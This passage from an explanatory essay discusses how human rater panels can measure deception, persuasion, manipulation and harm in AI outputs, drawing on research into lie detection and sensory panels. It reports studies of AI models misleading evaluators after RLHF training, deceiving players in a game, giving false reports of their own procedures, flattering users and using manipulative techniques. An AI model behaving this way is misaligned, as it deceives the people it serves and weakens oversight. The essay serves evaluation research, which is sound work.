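Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained people. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. It improved recognition of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but barely improved recognition of truths (0.06).

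An earlier meta-analysis by Driskell (2012) reported a larger overall effect, 0.50, from 16 published studies. Hauch and colleagues think this was too high because Driskell treated comparisons that shared a control group as independent and left out unpublished work, which tended to find smaller effects. The 13 studies that Driskell missed showed an average effect of 0.08.

A gain on lies alone may only mean that people have become more suspicious. The top row of this table uses Bond and DePaulo's averages, and the other two show what might happen if training raised the share of lies detected to 60%:

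| | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| After training, if people are only more suspicious | 60% | 52% | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| After training, if people tell lies from truths better | 60% | 39% | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The average result in Hauch and colleagues' meta-analysis looks more like the bottom row, since people recognised more lies without misjudging more truths. But only 11 of the 30 studies reported accuracy for lies and truths separately, and their results for truths conflicted. Most studies didn't report enough data to calculate a criterion.

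There is also direct evidence that training can change suspicion alone. In an experiment by Masip and colleagues, described by Hauch and colleagues, some people learned useless signs of lying and others learned useless signs of honesty. Their judgments shifted strongly towards what they had learned to look for. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, a review of research on suspicion, reports mixed results, but in some studies suspicious people recognised more lies and fewer truths. Training probably produces some real improvement and also changes the criterion, but the published figures don't cleanly separate the two effects.

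Training on what people say, such as whether an account is detailed and logically structured, had an effect of 0.65, compared with 0.28 for training on gestures and voice. This is encouraging for raters of AI outputs, who usually have only words to judge. Telling people whether each judgment was right had an effect of 0.19, which almost disappeared when one unusual study was excluded. Trainees in the wine experiments learned from feedback how strong a flavour should have seemed, but people who are told that a statement was a lie don't learn which signs they should have noticed.

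Most of these courses were also very short, with a median length of 30 minutes, compared with about 40 hours of training for an olive oil taster. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect. In *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications*, trainees learned to look for complications, which are details that make a story less straightforward, such as a missed train. They correctly identified complications 67% of the time in practice but only 29% of the time in the main test, and their lie detection didn't improve. A panel leader would have kept them in training until they could identify complications. Longer training might therefore work where a brief course failed, though it wouldn't help with lies that leave no sign.

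### People judging AI answers

In most of the available experiments with AI outputs, people also do poorly. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had made 26 of the scores wrong by at least two points, too high or too low, on a five-point scale. The participants had already watched and scored the videos themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the system could be wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. Their sensitivity was about 1.1, far better than the average for human lies, but they missed more than half of the errors because their criterion for flagging a score was cautious.

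People do worse when they have only a conversation to go on. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), members of the public played a detective game in Italian. They could ask each of two AI agents up to four questions, and then had to choose which one to shut off. One of the agents was allowed to deceive them. Players chose correctly in 56.6% of 415 completed games. In a two-option choice, that corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.2, the same as people's sensitivity to human lies. The game gives no false-positive rate because every player had to accuse exactly one agent.

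Unlike many human liars, the deceptive agent gave clear signs of deception in its answers, which were shorter, more hedged and less helpful. A simple rule based on these features identified it 75.6% of the time, so training might help people considerably in this game. But these features may result from the instructions that Candussio and colleagues gave the agent. A model that deceived without such instructions might write long, confident and helpful answers, which raters trained on the game could mistake for honest ones.

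The most discouraging result comes from *The Compliance Gap* (2026), in which ten volunteers judged from text alone whether a model had followed instructions about how to work. They classified 29 matched pairs of sessions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.13, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses correctly. The study was small, and the researchers made the task difficult on purpose. Still, an honest claim to have followed a procedure can look just like a false one, and more practice with the same texts wouldn't show raters what the model had done.

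Trust in chatbots affects people's judgments much as a criterion does. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An evaluator who tested raters only on correct chatbot answers would mistake their trust in the chatbot for skill at judging its answers.

Training models on human approval can make their errors harder to catch. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that such training made models more convincing without making them more correct. The rate at which evaluators with limited time accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming tasks. The models were much weaker than today's, but errors that raters could catch in an old model may still be harder to spot in a new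 one. This is a reason to renew a panel's reference samples whenever a new model comes out.

### Giving raters evidence

An untrained person with the test log may judge the agent's report better than a trained person without it. The main alternative to training raters is therefore to give them sources, tools, more time or a critique of the answer. Several experiments have tested critiques by having two AI models defend opposite answers in a debate.

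Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The participants then read a debate with three short turns for each side and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only modestly above chance. Combining several people's votes, with weights, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

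*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. An assistant can therefore make raters less accurate if nothing challenges its argument.

An automated lie detector's accuracy also limits how much it can help people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged statements with advice from either a good detector or a poor one. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is guessing. People reached 0.76 with the good detector's advice and only 0.57 with the poor one's. The good detector alone reached 0.90.

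None of these experiments compared the benefit of giving people the original evidence with the benefit of training. Earlier research reviewed by Carro and colleagues suggests that evidence matters. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had a source text that the judges couldn't see, but short debates without full access to the text didn't help. The teachers in the study by Dong and colleagues, however, missed most of the planted errors even though they had the evidence and the researchers had removed errors that the experts couldn't check from the video. People also have to know where to look, and training might teach them that.

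A fair comparison would randomly assign raters to four groups, which would get training, the logs, both or neither. All groups would judge the same 200 agent reports, half of which contradict their logs, with the same time for each report. If the logs alone raised sensitivity from 0.2 to 2.5 and training added nothing, the company should spend on better records. If the group with both did much better than the group with only the logs, training would be worthwhile, but mainly as training in checking evidence. Most plausibly, training would add little when the log has five lines and much more when it has 5,000.

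### False alarms when deception is rare

Even excellent raters produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare enough. The share of flags that are correct depends on the prevalence of deception (*p*), the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F):

share of flags that are correct = p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are deceptive, which makes 100 deceptive outputs and 9,900 honest ones:

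| Rater | Deceptive outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the experts in *EduPanel* (H = 44%, F = 10%) | 44 | 990 | 4% |
| Well trained (H = 90%, F = 5%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Well trained, with very few false alarms (H = 90%, F = 1%) | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The well-trained rater in the middle row has a sensitivity of 2.9, but about 85% of that rater's flags are wrong. At a prevalence of 1%, a rater who catches 90% of deceptive outputs needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half the flags to be right.

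An ordinary qualification test can't confirm that a rater's false-alarm rate is below 1%. A rater whose true rate is 1% has about a 37% chance of judging 100 honest texts without a false alarm. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the rater would have to judge about 300 honest texts without one. The test should also contain few deceptive texts, because raters may change their threshold for calling a text deceptive when deception becomes rarer.

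Flags are still useful if someone checks them. If a second, equally good rater independently judged the 585 outputs that the well-trained rater had flagged, the second rater would also flag 81 deceptive outputs and about 25 honest ones, so 76% of the flags they agreed on would be correct. Real raters often make the same mistakes as each other, so the improvement would be smaller unless the second rater had more evidence, such as the full log.

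*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with automated judges at MagicSchool AI, which makes AI products for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. The company then required several runs of a judge to agree on each flag, chose a suitable model for each judge and softened the scoring rules. The share of correct flags rose to 49%. The judges still caught every case in a set of blatant failures, but that set didn't test whether they had begun to miss subtle ones.

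False alarms also distort the overall deception rate that a company might use to decide whether to release a model. The well-trained rater flags 5.85% of the 10,000 outputs. If the next model deceived twice as often, the rater would flag 6.7% of its outputs. The rater would also flag about 6.7% if the model stayed the same but the rater's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 5.9%. To tell whether deception has doubled, a company therefore has to measure its raters' false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

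### What a panel could measure

A panel is most likely to judge deception correctly when raters can check a false statement against a document, a log or a calculation. The evidence determines the assigned value, and raters can practise finding the contradiction. Such statements include an agent's false reports of its own actions, if the company keeps complete records and shows them to the raters.

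True but misleading statements are harder to measure than false ones, but trained raters can compare a text with its source and identify what the writer left out. To find out whether the omission misleads people, researchers can directly test what ordinary readers believe after reading the text.

Raters can measure lies in the strict sense only if evidence outside the statement reveals them. This evidence might be a contradictory answer in another conversation, an action that makes sense only if the model knew the truth, or the model's written reasoning. Raters could learn to look for it, although it will be incomplete. Cooney and colleagues could verify their models' beliefs because the models wrote them out, but Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may be able to deceive without writing out their beliefs.

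If a lie and an honest mistake produce the same text and the same record, no training can help a rater tell them apart. Any rule the rater applies would flag both equally often, so the hit rate would equal the false-alarm rate and sensitivity would be zero.

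## Judging persuasion and manipulation

A rater can check a false statement against a source, but no source can settle whether a text is persuasive, because that depends on what happens to its readers. It is also easy to confuse how persuasive a text seems, how far it changes readers' views, and whether it does so by illegitimate means. Suppose a campaign tests three appeals for a new bus route:

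| Appeal | How persuasive people think it is | Rise in support | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant essay on the pleasures of bus travel | Very | 0 points | Legitimate |
| Dull list of accurate journey times | Hardly at all | 5 points | Legitimate |
| False claim that the funding offer ends tonight | Fairly | 5 points | Illegitimate |

An experiment can measure how much support rises, but it gives the journey times and the false deadline the same score. Telling them apart requires a definition of manipulation and someone to apply it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion gives people facts and sound reasons and lets them think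 these over. Under this definition, an attempt at manipulation is wrong even if it fails, and any damage it causes is a separate harm.

### Predicting what persuades

Health campaigns often choose between messages by asking people how persuasive each one is. In a 2018 review of 151 comparisons between two messages, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that these judgments picked the more effective message only 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

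Other evidence seems more encouraging. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But this correlation compares people, whereas a campaign has to compare messages. The two comparisons can give opposite answers, as in this invented example with four readers for each leaflet:

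| | Readers' ratings | Average rating | Change in readers' attitudes | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Leaflet B | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 |

Across the eight readers, the correlation between rating and attitude change is 0.90. But leaflet B changes attitudes more than leaflet A, which gets the higher average rating.

Something similar may have happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the pre-tests for *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages in experiments, and none consistently increased people's intention to follow the guidelines more than a standard public health message did.

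Professional experience doesn't seem to help people much in predicting which messages will persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects, and both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the effects, but after adjusting for this, the researchers found that the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Of the professionals, 91% were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

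Experts sometimes predict a message's effects better than laypeople. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages about masks, and both expert groups were more accurate than the laypeople. However, all three groups overestimated the effects, and seven messages is a small sample.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

People can also agree on a prediction that turns out to be wrong. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues, 2025), 795 people predicted how 60 news articles would affect readers who doubted climate change. Climate advocates expected no effect, and sceptics expected the articles to make other sceptics more doubtful. When tested on 1,000 American sceptics, the articles raised concern about climate change by more than 0.2 standard deviations.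 They did not change donations or overall support for climate policies, so the pessimistic predictions were more accurate about action than about beliefs.

A panel leader who is wrong about what persuades people could teach raters the same mistake through the reference scores. If the leader wrongly believed that emotional stories persuade people better than statistics, raters trained on those scores could pass every check on precision and agreement while measuring storytelling rather than persuasion.

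General theories of persuasion are a poor basis for reference scores. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Features such as tone, emotion and testimonials explained very little of the difference in the advertisements' effects. Some features were associated with larger effects in the 2018 elections but not in 2020.

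### Attitude change as an assigned value

Measured attitude change would give a panel a better answer key. The evaluator randomly assigns ordinary readers a reference text or an unrelated one, then asks how strongly they agree with the claim at issue, from 0 to 100. A text's effect is its readers' average agreement minus the control group's. The panel leader can train raters on some of the texts and test them on the rest.

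Unlike many assigned values for olive oil, these don't depend on a consensus of trained people. But the differences between texts may be too small to measure cheaply. Hewitt and colleagues analysed three groups of elections separately and found that the average advertisement changed vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the group. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was 1.5 points in one group, 0.5 in another and 0.3 in the third.

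Suppose individual readers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, after the evaluator has allowed for their earlier views. The standard error of a text's average is then 20 divided by the square root of the number of readers. Errors in the control group's average don't affect the order of the texts, because they change every measured effect by the same amount. If effects and errors follow bell curves, the measured effects put two random texts in the right order this often:

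| Readers per text | Standard error | Right order, if true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 | Right order, if true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 70% | 58% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 81% | 65% |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 90% | 75% |
| 6,400 | 0.25 | 95% | 85% |

With 400 readers per text and the smaller spread, the answer key puts about 35% of pairs in the wrong order. A rater who knew every text's true effect would match the key only 65% of the time, and the feedback would regularly mark that rater's correct judgments as wrong. The forecasters in the study by Broockman and colleagues were also scored against a noisy key, with about 390 observations per message even counting the control group. Unless the analysis fully allows for this noise, people will look worse at predicting persuasion than they are.

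Noise also exaggerates the most extreme results, so the panel leader shouldn't use the measured effects directly. A better estimate moves each one towards the average:

assigned value = average effect + R × (measured effect − average effect)

Here R is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the standard error is 1, R is 0.2. If the average effect is 3 points and one text scores 5, its assigned value should be 3.4. The leader could also train raters on texts whose effects differ by many points, but they would learn to make only coarse distinctions.

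Even a precise value applies only to the outcome measured and the group of readers tested. Attitudes are often a reasonable substitute for behaviour when comparing messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which drew on 317 studies, found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But results may not carry over to another country. Akbulut and colleagues ran their tests in the UK, the US and India, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

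### Experiments with persuasive AI

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used attitude change as their main outcome. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with AI models. A panel leader would need about as many people to test 50 reference texts on 1,600 readers each.

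The 2025 study also shows that measured attitude change is a useful training signal. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations, far more than a human trainee could read, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Using the model to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6.

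The human raters in this study were professional fact-checkers. They counted the checkable claims in a sample of the conversations and scored the claims' accuracy, but didn't judge persuasiveness. Their counts correlated with an automated system's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the study's experimental conditions. People can learn to count claims, and the count may predict persuasion better than their ratings of how persuasive a text is. But the 44% describes averages over many conversations, so the count could be a much poorer guide to how persuasive a single text is.

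The later study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI models changed readers' attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's attitude and what the AI would have said instead.

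After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). They were learning to persuade rather than to judge, so the result is only indirect evidence about training a panel. The feedback was also very noisy, because each figure came from one person and each debater had held only about 20 conversations. Feedback averaged over hundreds of readers might have taught them more.

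Some laboratory tests have relied on people's judgments of how persuasive a text seems. For the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), human graders compared replies from AI models with human replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The graders judged the models' replies more persuasive about 80% to 90% of the time. Those judgments don't measure whether the models' replies would have changed anyone's mind.

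### Rating manipulative techniques

Akbulut and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro's use of manipulative techniques separately from its effect on participants. The 10,101 participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model or read one-sided information cards. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques. They looked for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency.

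An automated judge found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of the replies about policy when the researchers had asked the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. But the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on other groups with more, though these analyses were exploratory and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The results still suggest that counting manipulative techniques and measuring persuasion are poor substitutes for each other.

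People also had trouble recognising the techniques. On clear examples labelled by two to five professors, the automated judge was right 94.8% of the time. The researchers also collected harder cases, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked two lay raters to label each one using written definitions and examples. The judge matched only 57.3% of these labels. When experts labelled a small number of the hard cases, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters.

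Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge applies a more stable idea of manipulation than the lay raters do. An alpha of 0.15 is weak support for this, because it is only slightly better than chance. The hard cases also contained no obvious negative examples, which probably lowered agreement. The study doesn't establish whose labels were right, but it suggests that written definitions and a few examples don't prepare raters well enough for borderline cases. A panel could practise on those cases with explanations.

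Some techniques can be partly checked against facts, which would help with setting assigned values. A writer can add a false deadline to an appeal to sign a petition, and a rater who has the real closing date can identify it. Appeals to fear are harder to judge, because a warning that smoking causes cancer may frighten people but is also true and relevant. Raters could first mark whether the text appeals to fear, then check whether the danger is real and whether the text exaggerates it. Deciding whether the remaining emotional pressure is acceptable requires a value judgment, so the evaluator should record who made it and why.

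### When the text changes the rater

A persuasive text can change the opinions of the person scoring it, who may then find its arguments stronger and its methods fairer. Olive oil panels don't have this problem, because although an oil can tire a taster's palate, it contains no arguments to persuade the taster.

The policy experiment by Akbulut and colleagues illustrates the risk. The model was trying to win participants over to one side, yet they rated it above the middle of the scale for being balanced and objective. They gave it an average of 3.70 out of 5, and 3.50 when it had instructions to manipulate them.

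The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were also poor at noticing false claims in conversations meant to persuade them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. In another experiment, an AI model tried to raise money for Save the Children, mainly with facts about what donations achieve. People rated it above professional fundraisers on all seven techniques in the questionnaire, and the largest difference was for helping them make concrete plans to act. The researchers warn that such uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

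It is uncertain whether people are persuaded because they judge a message effective, or judge it effective because they are persuaded. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two sets of data on messages that appeal to fear. Both fit the first explanation better, but each was collected at a single point in time, which makes it weak evidence about the order of events.

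Raters can also favour a text because it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with AI models. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated these answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more.

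Flattery is easier to measure by comparing a model's answers than by asking the person who receives them. An evaluator can ask the model the same question twice, reversing the user's stated opinion the second time. If the model rates a business plan as excellent when the user likes it and poor when the user doesn't, its rating depends on the user's opinion. A rater can spot the change without knowing whether the plan is good.

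### Protecting raters' judgment

The simplest precaution is to separate the roles. Ordinary readers have the conversation and report only their views before and after it. Trained raters read the transcript later and mark the techniques the model used. They should know the model's hidden goal, if it has one, because that helps them recognise one-sided information. They shouldn't know how far the reader's views changed.

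Raters should also mark specific techniques and the passages that contain them before they give an overall score. A general impression may still influence their ratings. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* found that people's judgments of a message's overall impact were distinct from their judgments of its specific features, but that both might reflect a single underlying judgment.

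A panel leader can use paired texts to check whether a rater's politics affect the scores. One text might falsely claim that a petition for police facial recognition closes tonight, while the other makes the same claim about a petition against it. A rater who gives these texts 3 and 7 for manipulation may be scoring the cause as well as the technique. The leader should use several pairs on different issues, because a single difference in scores could be ordinary inconsistency.

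The panel leader can also record raters' own views before they read a text and after they score it. Suppose raters whose views moved at least 10 points towards the text give it an average manipulation score of 3, and the others average 6. Being persuaded may have made the first group more lenient, but people who thought the text was fair may also have been more willing to accept its conclusion. The leader could investigate by giving a random half of the raters a balanced briefing before they read the text. If the briefed raters' views change less than the other half's and their manipulation scores are higher, persuasion was probably affecting the scores, although the briefing may also have helped them notice what the text left out.

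Raters may read hundreds of persuasive texts, and some effects last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would add to the effect. Until someone does, rotating raters between issues and balancing the number of texts on each side would be sensible.

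### Measuring readers instead of training judges

There is a strong case for measuring persuasion without trained judges. Evaluators need an experiment with ordinary readers to create the panel's answer key, and the same kind of experiment can measure a new model directly. It also shows how the model affects typical readers rather than people selected for their skill.

Reader experiments also have weaknesses. A measured effect depends on the comparison group. In the supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people were less likely to strengthen their existing preference after talking to a model that hadn't been told to manipulate them than after reading the cards. The cards were unusually effective, so the model might have looked more persuasive next to a weaker alternative. The researchers also used fictional supplements and investment funds, because it would be unethical to talk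 people into real harm. As with the bus appeals, a test of attitudes can't show whether the means of persuasion were legitimate.

Readers' approval is an even poorer substitute for trained judgment. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) describes releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrawing it within days. The model had done well in trials with users, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. A panel given a definition of sycophancy, and examples in which the user's stated opinion was reversed, could have turned the testers' vague concern into a score.

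Trained raters are therefore more useful for identifying techniques than for predicting effects. A company that still wants a panel to predict persuasion could test it on 40 new texts, each read by at least 1,600 people, and compare the panel's ranking with one by untrained people and one based only on the number of checkable claims. If the trained panel predicts no better than the claim count, the company should use the count and spend the training money on more readers.

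## Judging harm when people disagree about it

Two people can agree on everything a chatbot's answer contains and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Suppose an answer gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. One rater has used such information safely for years, while another has lost a relative to an overdose. A food laboratory would retrain an assessor who kept scoring oils differently from the assigned values, but if these two raters disagree about harm, it isn't obvious that either has made a mistake.

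### Two views of disagreement

Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and heard opposing views about disagreement among raters. One developer saw low agreement as a barrier to overcome, because a benchmark can't be valid unless it is reliable. Another had organised repeated training sessions and group discussions to bring experts' ratings of mental health material closer together. A third considered safety subjective and wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of opinion. The researchers found their interviewees mainly through their own contacts and social media, so the interviews can't show how common each view is.

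A panel leader who treats disagreement as error will retrain a rater whose judgments differ from the group's. If that rater has different values, or faces a danger that the others don't, retraining removes the information that made the rating worth collecting. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats variation as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, and as signal if the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Ratings of harm usually contain both kinds of variation.

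*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 198 of them (94%) acknowledged uncertainty of some kind, including uncertainty from unstable models and limited samples. Li and colleagues also cite this review, but they describe the 94% as the share that disclosed uncertainty about their labels. The figure doesn't show how many had uncertain labels. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate or a failure rate. Only 36 separated harms into levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

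### 123 raters for every conversation

Three ratings per item are too few to study disagreement. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Each conversation in a second set of 990 has 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the US.

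Of the 36,400 ratings that remained in the smaller set, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Some demographic groups agreed more closely among themselves than others. Agreement was highest among Latine raters by a standard measure of reliability, but among White raters by two other measures.

In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. They alone considered 30% of the conversations unsafe, while the crowd alone considered 4% unsafe. The experts, who also write guidelines for raters, may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed, or may have applied a stricter policy than most people would choose.

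Some of the crowd's disagreement could come from how the researchers combined the answers. They counted a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 detailed questions. If someone answered "yes" by mistake 2% of the time on each question, and the mistakes were unrelated, that person would be counted as calling 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet separated sincere beliefs from errors.

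### Separating mistakes from real differences

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, returned to the DICES conversations to find out why people disagreed. A language model first recorded what each conversation contained, such as a false claim or a change of subject, without judging whether it was harmful. The researchers then worked out a short set of rules that predicted when each rater would say "unsafe", and compared it with rules that predicted the experts' labels. They found three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

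| Cause | Example from DICES | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Some raters said "unsafe" because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply | Better training and checks |
| Unclear policy | Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user | Clearer policy |
| Different values | Millennials objected to a kind but evasive reply to someone who believed the Earth was flat, while older raters were more likely to accept it | Discussion of whose views should count |

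To test the method, the researchers had one language model label texts under two instructions, one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The rules they extracted from the two sets of labels showed the difference between the instructions. On two other safety datasets, such rules reproduced 71% to 91% of the labels.

The rules reveal a pattern, but a person still has to decide what caused it. A rater who flags a conversation because of the user's words may have misread the instructions or may think a chatbot should refuse to continue such a conversation. The panel leader could show that rater a harmful request followed by a plain refusal and ask which part is unsafe and why.

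When raters belong to known groups, a statistical model can estimate a separate correct label for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority that sometimes held a different opinion. The model's estimates of each rater's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone. The older model can score careful raters as incompetent because their group disagrees with the majority. The new model assumes that all careful members of a group agree, so it could make the same mistake about a careful rater who disagrees with their own group.

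That assumption looks doubtful for harm. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. The content of the requests explained 27% of the variation in the ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, but a person's background is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular request. The remaining variation could come from personal values or from inconsistency, and only repeated ratings by the same people can separate the two.

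People disagreed most about requests of medium to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. This is another reason to report results for borderline items separately.

### Three psychiatrists and one word

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute calibration session with practice ratings, but their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was only between 0.09 and 0.30 on the eight scales. Some of their widest disagreements were over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or suicidal thoughts.

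The worst scale was "boundaries", which covered how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI model. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague scored 4. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 would give a 3, which represents neither standard.

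Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreement. They have strong evidence that raters apply different standards, but a 90-minute training session is a weak test of what longer training could do. The paper also describes all eight scales as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but interprets high scores on the two harm scales as more harm. If the raters were also unsure which way those scales ran, some of their disagreement about harm came from misreading the scales.

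Part of the dispute about boundaries disappears if three questions replace the scale: whether the response includes a statement that it comes from an AI, whether it includes a claim to offer therapy, and whether it includes a suggestion to seek professional help. Both psychiatrists could give the same answers and still disagree about whether a response without a reminder is good enough.

### Separate people for facts and acceptability

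Food companies keep analytic judgments separate from affective judgments, which are about liking. A company that rates AI outputs could do the same. A trained panel would record whether an answer states a medical dose, omits a warning or expresses contempt for a group. A separate, representative sample of the public would rate how acceptable the answer is.

Food scientists link the two kinds of data through preference mapping. *Drivers-of-Liking (DOL) for Boiled Milk* describes the external form of the method, in which a trained panel scores each product on many attributes. Principal components analysis combines attributes that rise and fall together into a few dimensions, which become the axes of a map. Consumers rate how much they like the same products, and the researchers group people with similar patterns of liking. They then calculate the direction on the map in which each group's liking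 increases.

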